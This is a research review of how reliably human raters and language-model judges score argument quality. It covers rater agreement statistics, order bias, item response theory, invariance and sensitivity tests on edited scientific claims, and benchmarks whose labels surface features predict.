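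Lack of expertise also seems to lower agreement. On the Dagstuhl posts, the experts agreed with one another far more than the students or the crowd did. However, these experts had helped to write the taxonomy and had discussed their disagreements before they started. Without that discussion, the seven authors in the pilot agreed no better than the students later did. On 538 debate posts in GAQCorpus, Romberg and colleagues found alphas of 0.18 to 0.27 for expert linguists who had not devised the taxonomy and 0.15 to 0.17 for the crowd. The Dagstuhl experts' higher agreement may therefore come partly from a shared reading of the guidelines rather than from expertise.

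Finally, raters may disagree because they have different standards or beliefs, and more than one rating may be defensible. The IBM workers agreed closely on which side an argument took, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain their disagreement about quality. In the GAQCorpus pilots, some linguists gave lower scores to arguments about trivial topics, such as whether Batman is superior to Superman. Others scored them higher because they thought it was harder to argue seriously about such topics. Both approaches are understandable, but another line in the guidelines could have specified which one to use.

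Prior opinions also affect how people judge arguments. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024) cites research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people see arguments as stronger when they agree with the conclusion. This difference of perspective is also a bias when the task is to rate cogency.

If disagreement reflects stable standards, a strict rater should be strict throughout. *ARGUS* (2026) reports this pattern among seven students, though they judged whether argumentative comments told a story, not how good the arguments were. Their order of strictness stayed exactly the same across the dataset. This consistency rules out pure chance, but it could also arise if some students had misunderstood the definition.

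A low alpha alone cannot show whether annotators disagree because their perspectives differ or because they make errors. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.188 for judgements of persuasiveness and takes this as a sign that persuasiveness is irreducibly subjective, but tired or inattentive raters could also have produced that number. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that better task design could resolve from disagreement tied to who the annotators are, but places the two on a continuum. Romberg and colleagues favour differing perspectives as the explanation, but acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the variation was error.

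Researchers could test how much of the disagreement between raters is error by asking the same people to rate the same arguments again some months later, since raters who contradict their own earlier scores add noise. They could also ask raters for their reasons. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a more laborious check, in which several people rated arguments without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing and revising them. One rater's first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on average. After she had rechecked most of them, but before she saw anyone else's, the difference was 0.077. The margins of error are wide, and she could consult the verdicts of AI judges while she rechecked. Still, a good part of her original disagreement with the group seems to have come from mistakes that a second reading can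 fix.

### Averaging the ratings or keeping the disagreement

The usual response to disagreement is to improve the task, collect more ratings and average them. If raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts how much averaging helps:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two single raters, and $R_k$ is the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters. Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten ratings of each argument into two sets of five and found that the two sets' scores correlated at 0.42. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.13 between two single raters, which is consistent with the kappa of 0.12. Scores based on ten raters would correlate at about 0.59, and reaching 0.80 would take 28 raters.

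Even so, these noisy scores are informative. Gretz and colleagues showed new annotators pairs of arguments and discarded the pairs on which the annotators were badly split. In the very few pairs whose original scores differed by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new annotators always preferred the higher-scoring argument. When the difference was 0.25 or less, they preferred it 66% of the time.

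What averaging can't do is remove an error that the raters share. Suppose that an argument's true quality is $q$, that all $n$ raters share a bias $b$, and that each rater $i$ adds an individual error $e_i$. The average score is then

$$\bar{x} = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Adding raters shrinks the last term but does not change $b$. As described above, the length of the Dagstuhl posts alone predicted much of the experts' average scores. If length itself impressed the experts, adding a thousand raters with the same bias would give a very stable score that still rewards length. Gretz and colleagues limited the length of their arguments partly to avoid this kind of problem, and length correlated with their quality scores at only about 0.2.

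Some methods of averaging make the problem worse by treating dissent as error. The IBM scores give more weight to workers who tend to agree with others, and three of the collections in Romberg and colleagues' review excluded annotators who were inconsistent with their peers. This makes sense if the outliers are careless. But if nine raters out of ten regularly miss equivocations, the one who notices them will get the least weight.

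The alternative, called perspectivism, is to keep every rating and treat disagreement as information. Four scores of 2 have the same average as scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3, but only the second set shows that readers disagree about the argument. A scorer trained on individual ratings can predict that disagreement, or how a particular group would respond. Romberg and colleagues argue that this protects minority views, which averaging tends to hide. The approach could be applied to the Dagstuhl corpus because the second version of *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017) includes all three experts' scores.

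In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model on a large collection of datasets. The models were better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others, so annotators with minority views have so far benefited least. Perspectivism also preserves annotators' mistakes, which is a bigger problem for cogency than for effectiveness. Two readers can disagree about whether an argument persuades them and both be right about themselves. But if one reader says that the premises support the conclusion and another has spotted that a key word changes its meaning halfway through, the second is right, and a 50–50 split doesn't show that. For cogency it would be more useful to record the raters' reasons and have someone check them.

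These problems also affect any test of an automatic judge against human ratings, because noise in the ratings limits how well even a perfect judge can score. If the IBM scores have a reliability of 0.59, no judge should be expected to correlate with them above about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. How much this matters depends on what the judge is used for. In the study of persuasive dialogue, the ranking of 22 debaters stayed stable despite low agreement on individual comparisons, so such ratings may be good enough for comparing systems. An overseer who has to accept or reject a single argument can't reduce the noise by averaging over many items.

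Noise can also make a judge look better than the people it is compared with. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of an AI product, experts and two AI judges checked whether answers stated particular claims. Agreement between a judge and an expert averaged a kappa of 0.59 for one judge and 0.55 for the other, but agreement between two experts was only 0.48. The evaluation describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". A judge whose ratings fall near the middle of a divided panel will often agree with each member more than the members agree with one another, whether or not the middle is correct.

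## How closely automatic scores match human ratings

The most common way to test a judge is to have it score arguments that people have already rated, then compare the two sets of scores. Researchers used this test years before ChatGPT. In 2015 Isaac Persing and Vincent Ng published a program that scored the strength of the argument in student essays, based on 1,000 essays that six annotators had graded from 1 to 4. A year later Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych trained a neural network to predict which of two debate posts readers would find more convincing, using 16,000 pairs that crowd workers had compared. The Dagstuhl posts come from this collection.

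These programs learned from human labels, so they picked up anything that helped predict the labels, including the length of a post. A large language model needs no training on rated arguments. The user gives it an argument and a definition of cogency and asks for a score. This made judges far more convenient, but not immediately more accurate. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) cites 2023 research in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, did worse at ranking arguments than programs trained to do so.

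### Repeated runs and human ratings

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, who collected the student ratings of the Dagstuhl posts, also gave the posts to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. In each prompt, they included one post and the definition of one dimension, in either the experts' wording or the students' simpler wording, and asked for a score from 1 to 3. In some prompts, they also asked for an explanation. They ran every prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate rater.

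When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, PaLM 2's repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 for the three experts. The team had set both models to low randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike. Even so, PaLM 2's alpha fell to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the prompt asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.78 with or without explanations.

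PaLM 2's highest agreement with human ratings was 0.71, on appropriateness and global relevance. The team measured agreement only on posts to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. This restriction is reasonable because no judge can match people who contradict each other, but the experts were unanimous about appropriateness for just 53 posts and about global relevance for 66, and those were probably the easiest to score. PaLM 2 also gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked posts that were offensive or dealt with topics such as pornography.

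GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, with an alpha worse than chance. Generous scoring may explain part of this. GPT-3.5 gave mostly 2s when the prompt used the experts' definitions and more 3s when it used the simpler ones, whereas the experts' majority score for global sufficiency was 1 for three quarters of the posts. Alpha counts a constant gap between two raters as disagreement, so a low alpha could come from a generous judge or from one that does not recognise insufficient support at all. In either case, an overseer who relied on the scores would accept weak arguments.

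### Adding model ratings to a human panel

The team also proposed using language models as extra annotators alongside people, because adding PaLM 2's ratings eventually raised the agreement of the whole group. These are the alphas when PaLM 2 used the experts' definitions:

| PaLM 2 ratings added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To three experts** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
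| **To three students** | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Adding the first PaLM 2 rating to the experts' ratings lowers alpha from 0.40 to 0.37. A panel's alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, so this drop implies that PaLM 2 agreed with the experts at only about 0.34, less than they agreed with each other. Alpha then rises as more PaLM 2 runs are added, mainly because those runs agree with one another. With three experts and five runs, ten of the 28 pairs of raters consist of two PaLM 2 runs.

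Adding worthless ratings would also raise alpha. Suppose three people agree no better than chance, and someone adds five copies of one list of random scores. Ten of the 28 pairs now match perfectly, which lifts the panel's alpha from 0 to about 0.36, even though the added scores contain no information about the arguments. GPT-3.5 also followed this pattern. With the simpler definitions, adding its first rating lowered the experts' alpha to 0.30, but adding five ratings raised it to 0.42. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that repeated runs behave like different annotators. The rise in alpha is therefore no reason to trust the panel's scores more.

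### Ranking arguments from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two arguments than to score one. Ocampo and colleagues used such comparisons in May 2026 to test 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The arguments came from Webis-ArgQuality-20, a collection of 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs and decided which argument was better logically, rhetorically and dialectically, or whether the two were tied. The models answered the same questions.

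To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each argument $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Suppose readers compare three arguments, X, Y and Z, 15 times per pair. X beats Y ten times, Y beats Z ten times, and X beats Z 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds (10 of 15) and 4/(4 + 1) equals four fifths (12 of 15). The ranking is X, Y, Z. Strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well, since only the ratios matter. If X had beaten Z only nine times, no strengths would fit all three results, and the method would give the strengths that fit best. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, each pair has only one comparison, so the strengths depend on chains of results. Each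 argument appears in about 22 comparisons on average.

With three solved examples in its prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched the crowd's ratings most closely. The table compares its results, averaged over the three kinds of quality, with those of two trivial strategies.

| | Same choice as the crowd worker | Kappa as published | Rank correlation with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.477 |
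| Always choosing the first argument | 46.9% | 0.427 | 0.121 |
| Choosing at random | 35.8% | 0.286 | −0.014 |

Ocampo and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.493 as moderate agreement, but their published values cannot be ordinary Cohen's kappas, which should be zero for a rater who always gives the same answer and close to zero for one who answers at random. Applying the standard formula to the published agreement rates and shares of each label gives Llama about 0.19.

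The ranking is better evidence of skill. Llama's correlation of 0.477 is far above what either trivial strategy achieved, probably because many of its individual errors cancel out over 22 comparisons. A ranking like this could be of some use to a developer who wants to sort a large collection of arguments, but it would be much less useful to an overseer who has to choose between two particular ones.

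Only one crowd worker saw each pair, so researchers can't estimate how often another careful person would have made the same choice, or how much better a judge could have done. The crowd workers who rated IBM's arguments answered a different question, but they agreed with one another at a kappa of just 0.12, so 0.19 may not be far below what people achieve. The study also used models that were already old, the newest from early 2025, and no proprietary frontier models.

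The models' rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the crowd's. Qwen2.5 72B's ranking correlated with Llama's at 0.82 and with the crowd's at 0.47. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that combining different models would help because they may offer complementary perspectives. But the high correlation between the two best models suggests that combining those two would help little, since any mistakes they share would remain.

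Llama did about equally well on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, but this does not show that it can tell the three apart. The basic prompts differed only in whether Llama had to pick the "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger argument, and the study does not report how similar Llama's three rankings were. A model with one general impression of each argument could have produced similar results on all three.

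### Rankings and absolute scores

A judge can rank items in the same order as people and still give them very different scores. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) found this in *Debatable Intelligence*, which tested 23 models on 631 opening debate speeches. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. The speeches averaged about 600 words, much longer than the posts in most collections. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech.

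The team measured how well each judge agreed with individual annotators, using a form of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more. Some judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better. The team also calculated Kendall's tau between each judge's scores and the average of the 15 human ratings. Tau is higher when two raters put more pairs of speeches in the same order. The measures sometimes favoured different judges. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B but a lower tau, because it used the scale more as people did but was worse at ordering the speeches.

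Stronger judges generally gave lower scores than people and separated good speeches from bad ones more sharply. Qwen2.5 72B gave the expert debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as the annotators did. It gave about 1.5 to speeches written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, almost two points less than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 annotators may have smoothed out extreme human scores. Averaging could narrow the spread between individual speeches, but it can't explain the gap for GPT-2, because it doesn't change the mean over all the speeches. The annotators may have been lenient with poor speeches, in which case the judge was closer to the truth, but we can't tell who was right by comparing the scores.

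The team then used five of the best judges to score new speeches by GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025. All five rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result depends on whether judges tested on older material are still accurate on a different kind. GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. Pooling three weak judges improved tau by five points, but pooling the strong ones had no effect, as one would expect if they shared most of their errors.

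Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested more recent automatic judges on legal reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. The court asks whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers tried three prompts: one with little guidance, one with an expert's explanation of these steps, and one in which GPT-5.4 first worked out the steps from the court's official guide. Three senior law students and three automatic judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored how comprehensively each assessment carried out each step. All six could consult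 the court's own reasoning.

| Average comprehensiveness, out of 5 | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Steps explained by an expert | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Steps inferred from the official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Little guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 |

Every student and every judge ranked the three prompts in this order, but the absolute scores were less dependable. The ranking was also the same on conciseness, yet Claude's averages for the three prompts ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 4.9. If a law firm required an average of at least 4.2, all three prompts would fail with Claude as the judge and pass with DeepSeek.

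The judges matched people much less well on individual assessments. Their comprehensiveness scores agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, but the correlation with the students' average score was only 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the students' own alpha was just 0.09. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, but nearly all were near the top of the scale. If 0.09 is roughly the correlation between two students, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of three students a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. By that standard GPT-5.5 did fairly well and Claude did not, though with so few cases all these figures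 are uncertain. The judges agreed with one another much less on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08.

The judges and students also found faults in different steps. Under every prompt, the students thought GPT-5.4 was weakest on the last step, which requires weighing free expression against other interests. Under two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on legitimate aim. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted the restriction partly because prison staff could not reasonably check large amounts of such material for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's assessments missed this practical point and received only a 2 for the last step. An overseer who used the judges' scores to decide which parts to read closely might therefore focus on the wrong step.

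The range of quality in the material also affects these results. The debate speeches ranged from GPT-2's output to the work of expert debaters, which makes many of them easier to rank correctly. The legal assessments all came from one strong model, and most were good. Correlations are usually lower when the items differ less, so the judges in the legal study may be no worse than those in the debate study. However, the legal study is closer to the situation of an overseer who has to find the flaws in competent work.

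### Chance, ties and the order of the answers

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger audit in spring 2026, covering 21 judges from nine companies and about 541,000 judgments. They used three public collections of paired chatbot answers. MT-Bench contains people's preferences, JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. None is specifically about argument quality, but the audit shows how much the choice of statistic and test material can affect the results.

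On MT-Bench, each judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 judges, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But correcting 84.9% for that much chance gives (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77, which is only about eight points lower. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the raw percentage leaves out. On RewardBench, where people never recorded a tie, kappa averaged about ten points below raw agreement.

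If this explanation is right, the judges usually agree with people who have a clear preference but often pick a winner when people see no difference. Llama 3.3 70B behaved this way in the study of pairwise comparisons, where it called 4% of the logical comparisons a tie, compared with 14% for the crowd workers. A judge that seldom declares a tie can make two equally good systems look different.

Agreement with human preferences also poorly predicted whether a judge could recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B, whose choices best matched the crowd's on argument quality, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

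One reason judges fail is order bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The team also counted how often each judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
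| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The judges' kappas are close together on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench the two strongest judges are far ahead. Swapping the order of the answers changed few of these two judges' verdicts, and even fewer on the harder questions. The weaker judges were much more sensitive to order on the harder questions than on the easier ones, perhaps because position determines the verdict when a judge can't distinguish the answers by quality.

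Qwen 3 8B almost always repeats its own verdicts despite this bias, but Mistral 22B is more biased. In the pairwise study, Mistral 22B chose the second argument in about 90% of logical comparisons when its prompt contained no examples or criteria. Its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the crowd workers' ranking, yet its published kappa was 0.38. Llama chose the first argument in 65% of logical comparisons, while the crowd workers chose it in 45%.

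Norman and colleagues recommend asking the judge about every pair in both orders and distrusting any verdict that changes. They also recommend at least three repeated runs, a chance-corrected statistic, and at least two test collections, one based on preferences and one on correctness. In their own tests, they switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that several of the judges can do before answering, so these models might do better in ordinary use.

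### Separating the judge from what it judges

If two texts get different scores, the texts may differ in quality or the judge may be unreliable. Exam designers have a similar problem, because a wrong answer could mean a weak pupil or a bad question. They use item response theory, which estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' properties together. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to seven judges, with texts in place of pupils and different wordings of the judge's prompt in place of questions.

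Their version, the graded response model, gives the probability that a judge using prompt $p$ will award text $j$ a score of at least $k$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. (This $\alpha_p$ is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) If $\beta_{p4}$ is 0.5, a text with a quality of 1.5 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4 when $\alpha_p$ is 2, but only a 62% chance when $\alpha_p$ is 0.5. The score therefore gives much less information about the text's quality when $\alpha_p$ is 0.5.

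The team made small changes to each prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much the quality of texts with the same score varied between versions. It accepted a variation of up to 10%. It also required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o's results varied by 6% and those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 60%. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one made their ratings of chatbot conversations more reliable.

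This approach can help a developer decide whether to rewrite the prompt or replace the judge. It cannot show that a judge is measuring the right thing, because the estimates of quality come from the judge's own scores. A judge can be reliable without agreeing with people. In the team's results for images, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than for most of the text tasks, but the correlation between their scores and people's was close to zero. On the text tasks, which did not include arguments, the correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

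### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A judge's scores could correlate closely with human ratings of arguments for different reasons, and the correlation alone would not distinguish them. The judge might have checked whether the premises support the conclusion, or it might favor long and confident prose, as the raters do. The human ratings might also have been in its training data. The Dagstuhl and Webis collections have been public for years, and of the five model families that Ocampo and colleagues tested, only OLMo has fully disclosed its training data.

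The reason a judge agrees with human ratings matters most when it is used on new material. A judge that checks the support for a conclusion should still be useful when the arguments become more polished, but one that relies on polish will match human ratings only as long as the well-written arguments are also the well-supported ones. A capable model can write a bad argument well. Controlled edits to the arguments can show whether a judge relies on support or polish, which more human ratings of the same kind would not.

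## Whether scores change when the logic of an argument changes

In the example of the car-free city centre, replacing the transport engineer with a famous actor should lower the argument's score for cogency, while setting the same sentence in bold type should not change it. Researchers who test a judge with controlled edits like these need to know only whether an edit should change a text's score, not what the right score is.

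### Invariance and sensitivity

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues turned this idea into two conditions. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and changes its verdict when an edit changes the property that it is supposed to judge. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ is the text after an edit $T$, the two measures are

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the property}$$

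$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its sensitivity. Whether an edit should change the score depends on the criterion. Making a paragraph more formal changes its tone but preserves its logic, so the edit should affect a score for tone but not one for logic. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since changing "some" to "all" can invalidate an argument whose logic would be preserved if every sentence were reworded.

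Tests for bias, such as swapping the order of two answers, measure only invariance (S) and not sensitivity (R). A judge that gives every text the same verdict would pass all of these tests with $S = 1$, even though it has $R = 0$. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both of these useless judges, and also for one that tosses a coin between two verdicts.

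The score $S + R - 1$ is enough if the aim is only to screen out useless judges, because it is zero for all three. For that purpose, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single number can replace $S$ and $R$ is too strong. But an overseer also needs to know which errors a judge makes, and can't tell that from a single number. A judge with $S = 0.95$ and $R = 0.35$ and a judge with $S = 0.65$ and $R = 0.65$ both score 0.30, but the first misses about two thirds of the changes in logic, while the second changes its verdict after about a third of the harmless rewordings.

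A judge's $R$ and $S$ also depend on how large a difference in score counts as a new verdict. A lower threshold raises $R$ and reduces $S$. To compare judges fairly, the team asked each one for a graded score, then set the threshold so that $S$ was at least 0.90 for every judge.

### Claims that go beyond their evidence

The team tested whether judges could detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, a trial might support the sentence "the treatment may reduce pain in adults over 60". One kind of edit widened the claim's scope, as in "the treatment may reduce pain in adults". The other made the claim more certain, as in "the treatment reduces pain in adults over 60". The control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

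A language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Their decisions determined which edits should change a verdict. In an earlier version, the checking model made this decision and rejected all 12 certainty edits it received, each time on the grounds that the sentence had changed but the change did not matter. A test built from the edits it accepted would have left out the ones that are hardest for models.

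The three people agreed on 85% of pairs on average. The team removed unusable items, which left 246 edits that should change a verdict and 96 that should not. The seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, each from a different company.

| Judge | Invariance, S | Sensitivity, R | R for scope | R for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
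| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| **Average** | **0.945** | **0.319** | **0.383** | **0.262** |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go too far. Llama 4 Scout came close to giving the same verdict every time. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than 40% of these changes, and it gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. Because $R$ includes any new verdict, random changes and changes in the wrong direction can also raise it, which is another reason to read $R$ alongside $S$.

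The invariance figure of 0.945 is less impressive than it looks because it doesn't show whether extra length affects the judges. The team had planned two more control edits, meant to lengthen sentences without changing the claim, but these were excluded because the three people could not agree that the claim had stayed the same. The study also planned for four evaluation domains but gives no separate results for them, so we can't tell whether the judges did better in some than in others.

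All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to certainty, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. Sentence length explains at most part of this gap. Scope edits usually lengthened a sentence and certainty edits usually shortened it, but the gap was 0.149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and 0.073 among those that shortened it.

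The gap between scope and certainty edits also depends on how the edits are classified. Chen and colleagues counted the removal of a condition, such as "when taken with food", as a certainty edit. It could equally be a scope edit, since the claim now covers people who take the drug without food. Judges responded to 37.9% of these removals, compared with 21.0% of deleted hedges such as "may" and 23.5% of added intensifiers such as "substantially". If the removals count as scope edits, the gap grows to about 0.16. The judges' main weakness was therefore in detecting when a claim had become more confident. This matters for oversight because a system can make a weak result sound established just by leaving out "may".

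The team did not run several planned parts of the study, though some passages in the paper read as if it had. The abstract states that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the scope and certainty of its claims, but the body says that the team did not measure this. The conclusion refers to tests of whether polling several judges, or one judge several times, improves sensitivity, but an appendix lists these tests as "not yet run". The team also didn't collect the new human labels meant to show how much a flawed test set exaggerates a judge's accuracy.

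### Test labels that surface features predict

Chen and colleagues suggest that judges can miss so many changes in logic and still do well on standard tests partly because a program can predict many of the tests' labels without understanding anything. They trained simple statistical models on surface features of chatbot answers. One model used only length, another used ten counts and rates, such as those of punctuation marks, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of characters. None of the models had access to the evidence behind an answer or could reason about it.

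The paper reports that such models reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in public test sets when they choose between two answers, as judges usually do. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The range covers four test sets, not five as the paper states, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

| Test set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |
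| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

An attempt to remove a bias from a benchmark can reverse it. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by always choosing the longer answer. But the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs in the finished set, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right about 60% of the time. RM-Bench varies the style of its answers systematically and is much harder to predict.

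A predictable label isn't necessarily wrong. People who compared answers for MT-Bench may have been impressed by length, or the longer answers may have been better. Strings of characters also carry some information about content, so the third model didn't rely on surface features alone. Still, the right baseline for a judge on MT-Bench is 67%, not 50%, and a judge that scores 70% has shown little more ability than a program that counts characters and punctuation. The best judges in the 21-judge audit, which found hardly any length bias, agreed with people far more than 67% of the time, so surface features can't account for all of their success.

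### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

Tests of fallacy detection have a different gap, because they can overrate a detector that merely recognises argumentation schemes. They usually contain several types of fallacy and a "none" class for everything else, and a detector's false-positive rate is the share of the "none" class that it flags as fallacious. But a fallacy often has the same scheme as a sound argument. If the "none" class contains few sound arguments with that scheme, the detector can flag all of them and still have a low false-positive rate.

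Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked for such arguments in the "none" classes of four test sets. Two annotators found three among 183 items. The rest were mostly fragments, off-topic remarks and arguments that used unrelated schemes.

To build a collection called Scheme Foils, Singh and colleagues therefore had a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the missing arguments, starting from fallacious comments on news articles in the CoCoLoFa collection. For example, if a comment defended a claim about the climate by citing a talk-show host, the model wrote a new comment of similar length and tone that reached the same conclusion by citing a climatologist. Both comments use the scheme of expert opinion, but only the new one satisfies the critical question about expertise. The model also wrote a control, a sound argument on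 the same topic that used another scheme, such as generalising from a large sample. A second model, DeepSeek, removed items that did not fit, leaving 655 matched arguments and 738 controls.

They also trained a small classifier, ModernBERT, on CoCoLoFa. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the original "none" class and 58.9% of the matched arguments. If carefully written arguments simply confused the classifier, it would give the original fallacy's label to the controls about as often as to the matched arguments. Instead, the matched arguments received that label 40.9 percentage points more often. The classifier labelled 85.9% of the controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had evidently learned to recognise schemes, and often treated the scheme itself as the fault.

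Overall, the classifier flagged 93.5% of the controls, a higher rate than for the matched arguments. The instructions for writing the two groups differed, although Singh and colleagues say that the groups differ only in their scheme. For the controls, Gemini had to check that a reader would identify the intended scheme, and it did not have to keep the original conclusion. The schemes may therefore have been more obvious in the controls. This doesn't undermine the finding that the classifier responds to schemes, but it means that both 58.9% and 93.5% depend on how plainly the writer displays the scheme.

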